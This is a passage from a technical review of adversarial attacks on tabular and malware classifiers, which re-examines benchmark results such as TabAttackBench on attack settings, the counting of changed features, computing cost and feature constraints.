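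He and colleagues also describe the transformers as more robust than the simpler models, especially on the Adult dataset. The table doesn't support this for FT-Transformer, since FGSM attacks succeeded about three times as often against it as against the MLP.

FGSM often did as well as PGD. At ε = 0.3, their rates were within one percentage point of each other in 23 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset. PGD was ahead by more than that in 12, and FGSM in 9.

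On phoneme, FGSM reached 66.05% against logistic regression, a linear model, while PGD, the iterated version of FGSM, reached 54.49%. PGD's settings probably explain the gap. He et al. describe ten steps of ε/10, which add up to ε, but PGD starts from a random point. A feature that starts on the side that helps the attack reaches the limit of ε. One that starts on the other side ends somewhere between its original value and the limit. On average, a feature moves three quarters as far as it does under FGSM.

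At ε = 0.4 in the six-feature example, these settings would lower the score by 3.12 on average, but the attack needs a drop of 4 to succeed. BIM avoids this problem because it starts from the original input. Its misclassification rates match FGSM's on logistic regression for all eleven datasets.

### Carlini-Wagner in 2019 and 2025

The Carlini-Wagner attack's success rates in the benchmark range from 19.25% to 100%. The attack reached at least 99% in 14 of the 44 combinations of model and dataset, including all four models on the Higgs physics data, while DeepFool did so in 30. In 2019, Carlini-Wagner ranked above DeepFool.

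The most obvious possible explanation is the benchmark's limit of ten optimisation steps for each value of the constant c, compared with 200 in 2019. According to the benchmark's preprint, He and colleagues allowed ten values of c and used the same learning rate as in 2019, 0.1.

Ten steps are very few for an attack that uses the tanh substitution. The attack adjusts a variable v, which sets the feature's value x through x/(1 − x) = e^(2v). Adam changes v by roughly the learning rate, here 0.1, at each step. Ten steps therefore change v by about 1 at most, which multiplies x/(1 − x) by no more than about 7.4. A feature at 0.5 can rise to 0.88, but one at 0.01 can reach only 0.07. A one-hot column whose 0 is represented as 0.000001 stays below 0.00001. Trying another value of c doesn't help, because the optimisation starts again from the original input. With 200 steps, v can change by about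 20, enough to move any of these features across almost its whole range.

If the benchmark's software works this way, Carlini-Wagner could hardly change any categorical column. It would also work poorly on skewed numerical features, because rescaling puts most of their values close to 0. This fits its poor results on Adult and COMPAS, where most columns are categorical.

The explanation is less convincing for phoneme, which has five numerical features and no categorical ones. FGSM changed each feature by at most 0.3 and made logistic regression misclassify about half of the inputs it had originally classified correctly. Carlini-Wagner found no adversarial examples, even though ten steps should be enough for it to change features in the middle of their range by that much.

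Carlini-Wagner's failure on phoneme must still come from how the attack ran. For a linear model, it has the same best solution as DeepFool, as long as that solution stays within the features' allowed ranges, and DeepFool reached 99.91% on phoneme. A run with 200 steps would test how much the step limit matters, but He and colleagues don't report one.

The step limit can't explain DeepFool's failures in 2019, because it was twice as high as in the benchmark. The way the 2019 software handled feature limits is a more likely cause. The two studies also attacked different classifiers, so neither ranks the two attacks in general.

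### When a larger budget lowers the success rate

A larger budget ε permits every change that a smaller one does. The success rate in the benchmark's formula depends on whether a successful change exists within the budget, so it can't fall as ε grows. But the measured rate sometimes fell, as it did for BIM against FT-Transformer on MiniBooNE, a physics dataset, where it dropped from 100% to about 40% at the largest budgets. On the breast cancer data, BIM's rate fell from about 35% to nearly 0%.

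He and colleagues suspected that BIM's steps were too large. When they reduced the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and raised the number of steps from 10 to 20, the success rate stayed high as the budget grew. The earlier drop at large budgets occurred because BIM had missed changes that worked, not because the model had become more robust.

The effect can occur with a single feature. Suppose the feature starts at 0, the model misclassifies only between 0.45 and 0.55, the loss peaks smoothly at 0.5, and each step is a fifth of the budget ε. With ε = 0.5, steps of 0.1 take the feature to 0.5, where the gradient is zero, so the attack stops there and succeeds. With ε = 1, steps of 0.2 take the feature to 0.4, then 0.6, then back to 0.4, and the attack fails because the feature never lands between 0.45 and 0.55.

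The paper is inconsistent about the step size, which is ε/10 in the methods section but 0.2 by default in the discussion. The preprint gives a second explanation, omitted from the journal version, that a long move may cross the boundary more than once and end where the model is right again. An attack could guard against this by checking the label after every step and keeping any success. Researchers can also carry successes forward from smaller budgets, so that the measured rate never falls as the budget grows, consistent with the formula.

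### TabPFN and single-step attacks

TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained once, on a large collection of artificial tables. To classify a new record, it takes as input that record and labelled examples from the user's dataset, with no further training. Such models are called tabular foundation models.

Scholten, in a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compared TabPFN V2.0 with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine on five artificial datasets, with five features by default. Up to ε = 0.5, the attacks had similarly low success rates against all three models. At larger budgets, FGSM fooled TabPFN much less often than the other two. This advantage disappeared under PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have made TabPFN look more robust.

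Scholten's PGD was better suited to this test than the one He and colleagues describe. It took five steps of 0.4ε, 2ε in total, so a feature could cross the entire budget from any starting point. It also restarted five times. The success rate still fell on one dataset as the budget grew, so even this version missed some changes that would have succeeded. The two studies' budgets aren't comparable, because ε = 0.5 means half a standard deviation in Scholten's study and half of a feature's range in TabAttackBench.

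On a real breast cancer dataset, TabPFN looked more robust under both FGSM and PGD. Scholten then gave TabPFN adversarial examples made for logistic regression and the support vector machine, and it misclassified nearly all of them. The direct attacks had therefore missed changes that would have succeeded. The same pattern appeared on a spam dataset and, mainly at larger budgets, on a sonar dataset, but results on a radar dataset were mixed.

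This transfer rate has its own denominator, the number of examples that the first model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. These examples are included whether or not TabPFN classified the originals correctly, which makes little difference on data where TabPFN is rarely wrong.

Djilani and colleagues used a stronger procedure. It runs a gradient attack, then a slower genetic search, and keeps records consistent with known rules about the data. On a credit-scoring dataset with 28 features, TabPFN's accuracy on the positive class under attack was 8.5%, compared with 10.2% for TabICL, another foundation model, and 52.6% for the best specialised model. These results don't support the idea that TabPFN is inherently robust, although they come from different data and a single budget of 0.5.

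### Fair comparisons between bounded and minimum-distance attacks

A minimum-distance attack has no limit on how far it can move an input, so if its search works, it succeeds on nearly every input, whatever the classifier. The informative result is the distance it needed. A bounded attack's budget largely fixes that distance, so the success rate is more informative. Only FGSM had a limit, so its 25.84% and Carlini-Wagner's 100% in 2019 measure different things.

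Comparing two attacks at the same ε isn't fair if ε is measured in a different norm for each. In the six-feature example, FGSM's sign step succeeds once ε reaches 0.385, while DeepFool's change, including its overshoot, has an ℓ2 length of 0.86. At ε = 0.5, a benchmark would count FGSM as a success and DeepFool as a failure, although DeepFool's change is shorter in ℓ2. Measuring both in ℓ∞ would also be unfair to DeepFool, because it moves one feature by 0.53 and isn't designed to keep the largest move small.

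A fair comparison of two attacks uses one norm, preferably the one both were designed for. DeepFool and the usual version of Carlini-Wagner should be compared with an ℓ2 version of PGD. At each budget ε, the rate for a minimum-distance attack is the share of correctly classified inputs for which it found a successful change of length at most ε. Both attacks need the same feature scaling, and their success should be checked after rounding.

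Researchers can also turn a bounded attack into a minimum-distance one by searching for the smallest ε that works on each input. Scholten does this by repeatedly halving an interval that initially runs from 0 to 4. The method assumes that an attack that fails at one ε would also fail at every smaller ε. BIM's results on FT-Transformer violate that assumption, so the search can overestimate how far an input is from the boundary.

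Among TabAttackBench's published results, those on the two wine datasets come closest to a fair comparison. Both datasets have 11 features, and moving all of them by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.995, just under the standard ℓ2 budget of 1. DeepFool could therefore make any change the sign attacks could, as well as some that move a single feature by more than 0.3. On white wine, DeepFool matched or beat all the other attacks on all four models, but the margins were small, as the lowest rate for any attack was 93.27%. On red wine, FGSM, BIM and DeepFool were within 0.4 percentage points of one another on every model. Neither wine dataset shows the large gaps between bounded attacks and DeepFool that appear on Adult, which has 105 columns.

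## Counting the features an attack changes

Attacks with the same misclassification rate can differ in how many features they change. In the 2019 malware comparison, JSMA and PGD both fooled the classifier on nearly every program, but JSMA changed 4 of the 23 features and PGD changed almost all.

In TabAttackBench, He and colleagues divide the number of changed features by the length of the vector and call the result the sparsity rate, so a high rate means that many features changed. On the eight datasets with only numerical features, they report that FGSM, PGD and BIM changed 80–100% of the features and DeepFool changed 17–80%. Carlini-Wagner changed 0–74% on most of these datasets, but on the breast cancer data every attack changed more than 80%.

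These figures depend on what counts as a change, what counts as a feature and which inputs enter the average.

### How large a difference counts as a change

In the six-feature example, DeepFool's change is (−0.53, −0.36, −0.18, 0.09, 0.25, 0.45). From 1 to 6 features count as changed, depending on the threshold.

| Changes counted | DeepFool | Sign step, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| any | 6 | 6 |
| more than 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
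| more than 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| more than 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

For yes/no features, counting with a threshold of 0.5 gives the number of features that rounding would flip. DeepFool's count of 1 therefore describes the rounded vector, which no longer evades the classifier, while the fractional vector that does evade it has six changed features. A count is only informative if it comes from the vector that the researchers tested on the classifier.

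Carlini-Wagner's tanh substitution also turns a 0 into something like 0.000001, so a comparison without a threshold counts that feature as changed even if the attack did nothing.

This seems to have happened in TabAttackBench. He and colleagues write that Carlini-Wagner changed 0% of the features against logistic regression on jm1, the software dataset, but their appendix gives 99.93% for the same attack and model. The average ℓ2 distance in that appendix row rounds to zero. They don't explain the difference, but it could arise if the main results used a threshold and the appendix did not. Across all datasets, the appendix reports that Carlini-Wagner changed 89–100% of the features.

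The 0% is no more informative than the 99.93%. Carlini-Wagner changed no features there because it failed, as the previous section showed, although He and colleagues interpret the figure as evidence that the attack concentrates on a few influential features. Failure also explains much of the low share of features it changed on Adult and COMPAS, where it rarely changed a prediction. On Electricity, where it succeeded on at least 98% of inputs, it changed 64–69% of the numerical features.

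Counting only changes above a threshold can also create an apparent trend. He et al. report that Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool concentrate on fewer features as vectors get longer. For example, Carlini-Wagner changed 50–74% of the features on small datasets such as phoneme, which has 5 features, but 5–28% on MiniBooNE, which has 50. Its changes on MiniBooNE were also much shorter. Against the three neural networks, their average ℓ2 length was 0.03–0.05. If spread evenly, that is 0.004–0.007 per feature, compared with 0.04–0.14 on phoneme. A threshold of 0.01 would therefore exclude most of the changes on MiniBooNE and few of those on phoneme, even if the attack changed every feature in both.

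Researchers can count changes to discrete features without a threshold by rounding each value to a permitted one and checking whether it equals the original. Continuous features still need a threshold, and a study that reports counts should state it.

### Columns, categories and pixels

One-hot encoding makes a single change of category look like two changes. In the intrusion data from the first section, swapping one network service for another changes 1 of the 42 original features (2.4%) but 2 of the 122 encoded columns (1.6%).

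Fractional changes cause a much larger discrepancy. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that FGSM with ε = 0.3 changed an average of 3.68 of 12 features on the census dataset Adult when attacking logistic regression. In TabAttackBench, the same attack with the same budget and type of model changed 42.9% of 105 columns, or about 45. The two studies prepared the data slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large gap.

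The 2024 study apparently converted the columns back into categories before counting. With ε = 0.3, the column for the original category can fall from 1 to no lower than 0.7, and the others can rise no higher than 0.3. The original category still has the largest value, so converting back restores it. FGSM may have changed dozens of columns in that study too, but only changes to the four numerical features would be counted.

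DeepFool has no such limit, so it can change categories. Against a neural network on Adult, it changed marital status in 16.8% of the 6,513 records, race in 9.95% and sex in 5.3%. It changed an average of 4.74 of 12 features, the most of any attack on that network, compared with 3.69 for FGSM. In TabAttackBench, which counts columns, DeepFool changed fewer than FGSM on the same dataset. Which of the two changes more may therefore depend on whether researchers count columns or original features, although the models and software also differed.

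*COPYCAT* (Khormali, Abusnaina and colleagues, 2019) studied malware classifiers that turn each byte of a file into a grey pixel with a value from 0 to 255, arrange the pixels in rows and rescale the image to a fixed size. After rescaling, one pixel can combine several bytes, so the number of changed pixels is not the number of changed bytes.

Khormali and colleagues tested two classifiers that represent programs as images, one for Windows programs with 99.12% accuracy and one for IoT programs with 99.67%. They ran five standard attacks, including FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and looked for the changes with the smallest ℓ2 distance. The attacks fooled the classifiers, but none of the altered files would still run. A small distance between two images is therefore poor evidence that the altered program still runs. A method designed to keep the files working still reached misclassification rates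 of 98.9% for Windows and 96.5% for IoT.

### Which inputs enter the average

Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 inputs, changing 4 features in each, and changes 12 features in each of the other 50 before stopping. The average is 4 over successes and 8 over all attempts. If the attack instead returns the failed inputs unchanged, the average over all attempts is 2, so an attack can appear to change fewer features because it fails more often.

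TabAttackBench's formula for the share of features changed averages over all test inputs, but the published figures fit an average over successful attacks only. For example, BIM succeeded on 26 of the 114 breast cancer records against FT-Transformer, and the appendix gives the share of features changed as 83.59%. With 30 features per record, the 26 records contain 780 values, and changing 652 of them would give 83.59%. No whole number of changes among the 3,420 values in all 114 records rounds to that percentage.

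These successes include inputs that the model already misclassified. DeepFool stops as soon as the label is wrong, so it returns such inputs unchanged, and each one adds a zero to the average share of features changed. The effect is clear on the white wine and MiniBooNE data, where DeepFool succeeded on almost every input. The table lists each model's accuracy without an attack and the share of features that DeepFool changed, according to the benchmark's appendix.

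| Model | White wine, accuracy | White wine, DeepFool | MiniBooNE, accuracy | MiniBooNE, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 67.45% | 67.45% | 77.24% | 77.01% |
| MLP | 74.69% | 74.68% | 83.72% | 83.57% |
| TabTransformer | 73.16% | 73.15% | 84.97% | 84.80% |
| FT-Transformer | 75.20% | 75.12% | 84.02% | 83.82% |

The two figures are almost identical for every model, as they would be if DeepFool changed nearly every feature of the correctly classified inputs and left the misclassified ones unchanged. DeepFool's apparent selectivity in these rows comes from the model's errors, and a less accurate model makes the attack look sparser. FGSM also changes inputs that are already misclassified, so these errors don't lower its share, which was above 99% in all eight cases.

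The Higgs physics data roughly follow the same pattern. The appendix gives DeepFool's share as 60–68%, and dividing by each model's accuracy raises it to 92–94%, about the same as FGSM's. In their main results, He et al. give only 17–24% and call this the attack's most selective behaviour. A threshold could again explain the gap, since DeepFool's changes on Higgs had an average ℓ2 length of less than 0.02.

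The 2024 study supports this reading. Its attacks seem to have altered misclassified inputs too, so its averages don't include these zeros. He and colleagues found that, against logistic regression, DeepFool and FGSM each changed an average of 7.44 of 8 features on a diabetes dataset and 29.97 of 30 on the breast cancer data.

### Why PGD changes half of the categorical columns

Against the neural networks, PGD changed about half of the categorical columns in each of the three datasets that have them, while the other attacks changed almost none. He et al. suggest that PGD's projection step is "uniquely suited to navigating the discrete one-hot space".

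They explain the behaviour of the other attacks by the added distance from changing two columns to switch a category. This could apply to DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which try to keep the distance small, but it can't apply to FGSM, whose sign step doesn't take distance into account. On logistic regression, FGSM did change 40–52% of the categorical columns. Most of these columns are 0 and can only go up, so one would expect a share near half if about half of the gradients point upwards.

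FGSM did not change the neural networks' columns, so the gradients for those columns must have been zero. The networks probably use the columns only to identify the category and look up its learned vector, in which case a small change to a column would not affect the score.

If the gradients are zero, PGD's steps can't change the columns either, but its random start adds noise to them. Clipping removes this noise from only about half of the columns that start at 0 or 1, so the other half of the categorical columns should change, along with nearly all of the numerical features. The table compares this prediction with the share of all columns that He and colleagues report as changed for each of the three neural networks.

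| Dataset | Predicted for PGD | PGD | Gaussian noise | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 53% | 52–53% | 52% | 5% |
| COMPAS | 57% | 55–57% | 54% | 11–13% |
| Electricity | 75% | 75% | 75% | 45–50% |

PGD matches the prediction closely and changes almost the same shares of features as plain noise. BIM is the best test of the projection explanation because it uses the same projection as PGD and lacks only the random start, yet the shares it changes are about what it would reach by changing only numerical features.

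The distances also support this. Adult has 99 categorical columns. Adding random amounts between 0 and 0.3 to half of them gives an average ℓ2 distance of about 1.22, before the numerical features are included. If gradient steps had raised the same columns by the full 0.3, the distance would be about 2.11. PGD's average distance against the neural networks was 1.33–1.36, close to the value for random noise once the numerical features are included.

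Logistic regression provides another check, because all of its columns can have non-zero gradients. Ten steps of ε/10 are then enough to undo any noise that pushed a column in the wrong direction, so PGD's random start should not affect the count. On Adult, PGD and FGSM both changed 42.89% of the columns.

The benchmark probably used Foolbox, a Python library of attacks. In their preprint, He and colleagues describe DeepFool with 50 steps, 10 candidate classes and an overshoot of 0.02, all Foolbox defaults. In Foolbox, PGD starts from a random point by default, while BIM and FGSM start from the original input.

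The random start therefore explains PGD's high count at ε = 0.3 much better than the projection does, although this is inferred from the published figures. Running PGD without the random start would show whether it is the cause. Whichever explanation is right, the high count consists of fractional changes that disappear when the columns are converted back into categories.

### Does success require changing more features?

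He and colleagues also ask whether attacks that succeed more often make more noticeable changes. They combine four measures into an imperceptibility score, in which a lower value means a subtler change:

- the average ℓ2 distance
- the share of features changed
- the share of adversarial examples that are outliers compared with the original data
- the sensitivity, which is the sum of the absolute changes to the numerical features, each divided by that feature's standard deviation.

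They rescale the distance and the sensitivity to between 0 and 1, then score each attack by the harmonic mean of the four values. They call an attack effective if its success rate is above 65.9%, the highest rate for random noise, and imperceptible if its score is below 0.181, the lowest score for noise.

DeepFool had the best balance, with most of its results both effective and imperceptible. FGSM, PGD and BIM were mostly effective but perceptible. Carlini-Wagner's results were imperceptible but split into an effective group and an ineffective group.

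This ranking depends little on the number of features changed, because the smallest values dominate a harmonic mean. On Higgs with logistic regression, DeepFool's values were 0.0073 for distance, 0.5986 for the share of features changed, 0.1228 for outliers and 0.0046 for sensitivity. Their harmonic mean is 0.0110. If DeepFool had changed only one of the 28 features instead of about 17, with the other values unchanged, the mean would be 0.0102, an improvement of only 7%.

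He and colleagues also correlate each attack's success rate with the share of features changed (second column below) and with ℓ2 distance (third column).

| Attack | Share of features | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| BIM | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| PGD | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool | 0.21 | −0.54 |

Attacks tended to succeed more often where they changed a larger share of the features, but the relationship was weak. The highest correlation, 0.33 for Carlini-Wagner, accounts for only about 11% of the variation in success rates. If each correlation covers the 44 combinations of model and dataset, it must exceed about 0.30 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only Carlini-Wagner's does. BIM's, which is 0.296 before rounding, falls just short.

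The correlations also compare different datasets, so they don't show what would happen if an attack changed more features of the same input. Against the MLP, BIM changed 5% of the columns on Adult and succeeded on 30% of inputs. On Higgs, it changed 90% of the features and succeeded on almost every input. Most of Adult's columns are categorical and BIM couldn't change them, so the 5% figure results from the encoding and the model.

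DeepFool's negative correlation between success and distance has a similar limitation. He et al. call the attack efficient because it succeeded more often where its changes were shorter, but any good minimum-distance attack will succeed often and make short changes when a model's boundary is close to most inputs. DeepFool's success still had a slightly positive correlation with the share of features changed, so its advantage over the sign attacks is in how far it moves the features, and the benchmark gives no good evidence that it needs to change fewer of them.

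## What an attack costs to compute

Attacks that change few features can differ widely in computing time. In the 2019 malware comparison, JSMA and elastic net changed the fewest features, but elastic net took about 146 times as long as JSMA per program. Most of this gap comes from how many times each attack runs the classifier, which depends on the attack's settings as well as its method.

### Counting passes through the classifier

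A forward pass computes the classifier's scores for an input. A backward pass starts from one number, such as the loss or the score of one class, and computes its derivative with respect to every feature. One gradient therefore takes one forward and one backward pass, however long the vector is. Separate gradients for C classes take one forward pass and C backward passes.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
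|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| PGD and MIM, T steps | T | T |
| DeepFool, K steps | K | C · K |
| Carlini-Wagner and elastic net, S values of c, T steps each | S · T | S · T |
| JSMA, R rounds | R | C · R |

DeepFool and JSMA stop when the label changes, so K and R vary by input. JSMA also searches the features in each round, and the table leaves out this search.

Default settings affect these totals a lot. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of the library behind the 2019 results, lists a Carlini-Wagner default of 5 values of c with up to 1,000 steps each, or at most 5,000 steps. The elastic net default is 9 values, or at most 9,000 steps. Another library, adversarial-attacks-pytorch, runs Carlini-Wagner for 50 steps with a single fixed c. Two studies could therefore both use "Carlini-Wagner with default settings" while one does a hundred times as much computation as the other.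 PGD's default also changed from 40 steps to 10 in a later version of CleverHans' *attacks module*.

### What the 2019 timings consist of

FGSM, MIM and PGD do nearly the same work in each step, so comparing their running times gives a rough estimate of the time per step. MIM took nine more steps than FGSM and ran 0.53 ms longer, or 0.059 ms per extra step. PGD took 30 more steps than MIM and ran 1.50 ms longer, or 0.050 ms per extra step. A straight line through the FGSM and PGD times gives 0.052 ms per step plus a fixed 0.32 ms, about as long as six steps.

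Abusnaina and colleagues report the number of iterations for each attack but not how many values of c they tried. The estimates below use the CleverHans defaults for c, two classes for DeepFool and JSMA, and two rounds for JSMA.

| Attack | Gradients | Estimated time (ms) | Measured time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| JSMA | 4 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| MIM | 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| PGD | 40 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
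| VAM | 40 | 2.40 | 16.58 |
| DeepFool | up to 200 | up to 10.7 | 2.56 |
| Carlini-Wagner | up to 1,000 | up to 52.4 | 25.30 |
| Elastic net | 2,250 | 117.4 | 114.18 |

The estimate for elastic net is within 3% of the measured time. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because the estimate ignores an extra query that the default version of the attack makes in each iteration. Still, nine runs of 250 steps are enough to explain why the attack is so slow.

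Carlini-Wagner took about half the estimated time, enough for about 480 of the 1,000 possible steps. Early stopping could explain this, because CleverHans by default ends a Carlini-Wagner run if the optimiser stops making progress. It doesn't do this for elastic net. Abusnaina and colleagues may also have tried fewer than five values of c.

Elastic net's ℓ1 penalty adds little computation, since it only requires comparing each feature with its original value. With the same number of steps and the same stopping rule, the two attacks should therefore take a similar time. The 4.5-fold difference in the 2019 table seems to come mainly from settings, so it is weak evidence that sparser changes take more computation to find.

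DeepFool's running time is equivalent to about 43 gradient computations, or 21 steps. If it used all 100 steps on each of the 69 programs where it failed, its successful attacks took about nine steps on average.

VAM took about seven times as long as PGD for the same number of iterations. CleverHans builds a computational graph before it runs an attack, and a one-off delay of about seven seconds, spread over roughly 507 programs, would account for the difference. Abusnaina and colleagues don't say whether their times include this setup.

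Even elastic net would need only about a minute for all 507 programs, so computing time is no reason to prefer a weaker attack on a dataset this small. Computing time matters more in adversarial training, which runs an attack on the training examples repeatedly.

### Pairs and subsets of features

In each round, JSMA scores every available pair of features. There are 253 pairs among 23 features, and 210 among the 21 that remain after the first round. Scoring a pair takes a few additions and a multiplication, so the 463 scores for a typical program in the 2019 study add little computation.

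A digit image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels. JSMA's successful attacks on such images changed 32 pixels on average, which takes at least 16 rounds at two pixels per round. With ten classes, 16 rounds require 160 backward passes and about 4.7 million pair scores. A colour photo of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 input values and about 36 billion pairs.

Long discrete vectors have the same problem. A malware detector with 10,000 yes/no features has about 50 million pairs of features, and the 545,333 features in DREBIN form about 149 billion. JSMA therefore takes little computation on short vectors, whether or not they are discrete. Software that uses softmax probabilities could avoid the pair search, because it can find the two largest derivatives in one pass through the list.

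For short binary vectors, an attacker can also try every small set of flips. A vector of 23 yes/no features has

1 + 23 + 253 + 1,771 + 8,855 = 10,903

subsets of at most four features, including the empty one. Each requires only a forward pass. Even at 0.052 ms each, the cost of a full gradient step in the 2019 study, checking them all would take less than 0.6 seconds. JSMA is several hundred times faster, but the exhaustive search would show for certain whether four flips are enough and what the minimum is.

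This approach soon becomes impractical as the number of features or permitted values grows. If each of the 23 features had five permitted values, there would be about 2.4 million ways to change at most four of them. With 10,000 yes/no features, there are about 416 trillion ways to change exactly four.

### Why milliseconds don't carry over between studies

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers. One attack, σ-zero, which looks for sparse changes, ran for about 1,000 steps on each of several networks. It took 4.3 seconds on one network and 292.2 seconds on another, with almost the same number of passes. Running time therefore depends on the classifier as well as the attack.

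The amount of computing an attack needs also depends on the software. The table compares three versions of DeepFool on one network that classifies small photos. It gives the average number of passes per image, and the success rates include attacks that succeeded with a change of any size.

| Version of DeepFool | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time (s) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox | 57 | 56 | 15.7 | 100% |
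| Original code | 3 | 19 | 24.6 | 94.9% |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 329 | 1,643 | 317.8 | 94.5% |

The toolbox version took 20 times as long as the Foolbox version and succeeded slightly less often. The original code used the fewest passes but still took longer than Foolbox, so even the number of passes doesn't reliably predict the running time. FGSM is a clearer example. Five libraries ran it on another network at several budgets, all with about 40 forward and 20 backward passes and the same results. One took 1.1 seconds, while the others took 17 to 18.

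Batching can cause such differences. A graphics card can process many inputs at once, often in little more time than it needs for one, so the time per input falls as the batch grows. CleverHans runs Carlini-Wagner and elastic net on one input at a time by default. Abusnaina and colleagues don't report a batch size, but a step of 0.05 ms is so short that they probably processed many programs together.

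Early stopping also makes times harder to compare, because an attack then finishes sooner on a classifier that is easy to fool. According to the CleverHans documentation, checking the loss at every step can slow an attack that uses one of the library's optimisers, although it usually saves time overall.

### AttackBench's fixed number of passes

Cinà and colleagues gave every attack the same limit of 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the classifier counts the passes and, once the limit is reached, returns the correct label and a gradient of zero so that the attack can't make further progress. The benchmark then uses the best adversarial example found by then, even if the attack's own code would have returned a later, worse one. Bounded attacks have to search for the smallest budget ε that works within the same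 limit.

Cinà and colleagues score an attack by comparing its success rates across all budgets with those of a hypothetical attack that always finds, on each image, the smallest change any tested attack found. They call this score optimality, and an attack scores 100% if it matches that smallest change on every image.

Implementations of the same attack often scored very differently. APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, had an optimality of 90.9% under ℓ1 in its original code but only about 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. By default, the toolbox restarts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. The toolbox's version of Carlini-Wagner computes the gradients of two logits separately, although one backward pass through their difference would be enough. On the network in the DeepFool table, this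 version succeeded on 61.2% of images and the CleverHans version on 99.2%.

The benchmark also shows that stopping early can make an attack less effective. VFGA, a fast attack for sparse changes, averaged 388 forward and 18 backward passes on small photos, while σ-zero averaged 999 of each. VFGA's optimality was 80.2%, compared with 98.4% for σ-zero. On larger photos, VFGA's success rate fell to 63.6%, while σ-zero still succeeded every time.

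Counting passes makes comparisons fairer, but it leaves out work done outside the classifier, such as JSMA's search through pairs of features. It also counts a forward pass and a backward pass equally, although a backward pass usually takes longer. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't cover areas such as malware detection, but they expect the method to work there.

### Running times of categorical attacks

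For categorical attacks, the number of categories can affect computing time more than the number of features. Xu and colleagues also timed PCAA and the two greedy searches. For d features with W categories each and k allowed changes, ranking by trial takes about dW + kW runs of the classifier, because their version first tries every category of every feature. Ranking by gradient replaces the dW runs with a single gradient computation. PCAA's computation scales with the number of steps times the number of vectors it draws per step, and doesn't depend on k.

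The table gives average running times in seconds for at most one and at most five changed features.

| Method | Intrusion, 1 | Intrusion, 5 | News text, 1 | News text, 5 | Genes, 1 | Genes, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by trial | 35.4 | 43.2 | 15.3 | 15.9 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Ranking by gradient | 2.06 | 4.56 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| PCAA | 14.0 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 17.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 |

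The formula for ranking by trial fits the intrusion records well. With 20 features and 1,103 categories, it gives 23,163 runs for one change and 27,575 for five, an increase of 19%, while the measured time rose by 22%.

PCAA was much faster than ranking by trial on the intrusion records, but slightly slower on the news text and more than three times slower on the gene sequences. The gene sequences have only five categories per feature, so avoiding trials saves little time. Ranking by gradient was faster than PCAA on all three datasets, though Xu and colleagues say that PCAA offers the best balance between success and speed. With five changes on the gene sequences, ranking by gradient was about 80 times faster than PCAA, but its success rate was 12 percentage points lower.

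Trying all combinations of replacements for the selected features adds W^k runs instead of kW. With two changes on the intrusion records, this search added more than 1.2 million runs and took 2,028 seconds. With three changes, it took more than ten hours. On the gene sequences, five changes added only 3,125 runs, and the search took 8.3 seconds and succeeded about as often as PCAA.

Bao and colleagues report both running time and queries, the number of times an attack runs the classifier to get its confidence. They compared their attack, FEAT, with two greedy searches. FSGS uses no gradients and tests each candidate feature together with every subset of the features already changed, so the number of subsets doubles with each change. OMPGS works similarly but uses gradients to narrow down the candidates.

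| Data | FSGS, queries | FSGS, time (s) | OMPGS, queries | OMPGS, time (s) | FEAT, queries | FEAT, time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 24,000 | 0.52 | 7,000 | 1.25 | 887 | 0.14 |
| Intrusion records | 37,000 | 136 | 127 | 1.99 | 111 | 0.28 |
| Windows malware | 213,256 | 435 | 27,758 | 360 | 5,923 | 2.89 |
| Health records | 58,000 | 482 | 35 | 27.5 | 20 | 0.35 |

FEAT was the fastest of the three on every dataset, but the number of queries is a poor guide to running time. On the reviews, OMPGS made fewer than a third as many queries as FSGS but took more than twice as long. On the health records, it made only 15 more queries than FEAT but took almost 80 times as long. Bao and colleagues attribute the gap between OMPGS and FEAT to the gradient rankings, which OMPGS repeats much more often. The query counts don't include these rankings. A gradient takes especially long to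 compute on the health records because each patient's record becomes an array of 200 × 4,130 × 70, or about 58 million, numbers.

The time per query also varied for FSGS, which uses no gradients. It was about 0.02 ms on the reviews and 3.7 ms on the intrusion records, although both classifiers were the same type of neural network and ran on the same server.

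## When features depend on one another

A feasible record is one that a real object or event could produce. Each value must be within its permitted range, and the values must also be consistent with one another.

In their 2019 malware comparison, Abusnaina and colleagues define the density of a program graph as the number of edges divided by the largest possible number, which is n(n − 1) for n nodes. A graph with 20 nodes and 30 edges has a density of 30/380, or 0.079. Adding 5 nodes and 8 edges lowers it to 38/600, or 0.063. If an attack changes the counts to 25 nodes and 38 edges but leaves the density at 0.079, no graph can match all three values, although each is ordinary on its own. The next larger graph with exactly the original density has 38 nodes and 111 edges.

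The average number of edges per block also depends on the node and edge counts. Each edge touches two blocks and is counted twice, so the average goes from 60/20 = 3 to 76/25 = 3.04. The node and edge counts therefore cannot change alone.

The features JSMA changed included the numbers of nodes and edges. Density normally falls as a program grows, because most blocks lead to just one or two others, but JSMA could only increase feature values. Many of its four-feature changes may therefore correspond to no real program.

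### Kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Example | How an attack can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed feature | a value that the lender sets, not the borrower | masking |
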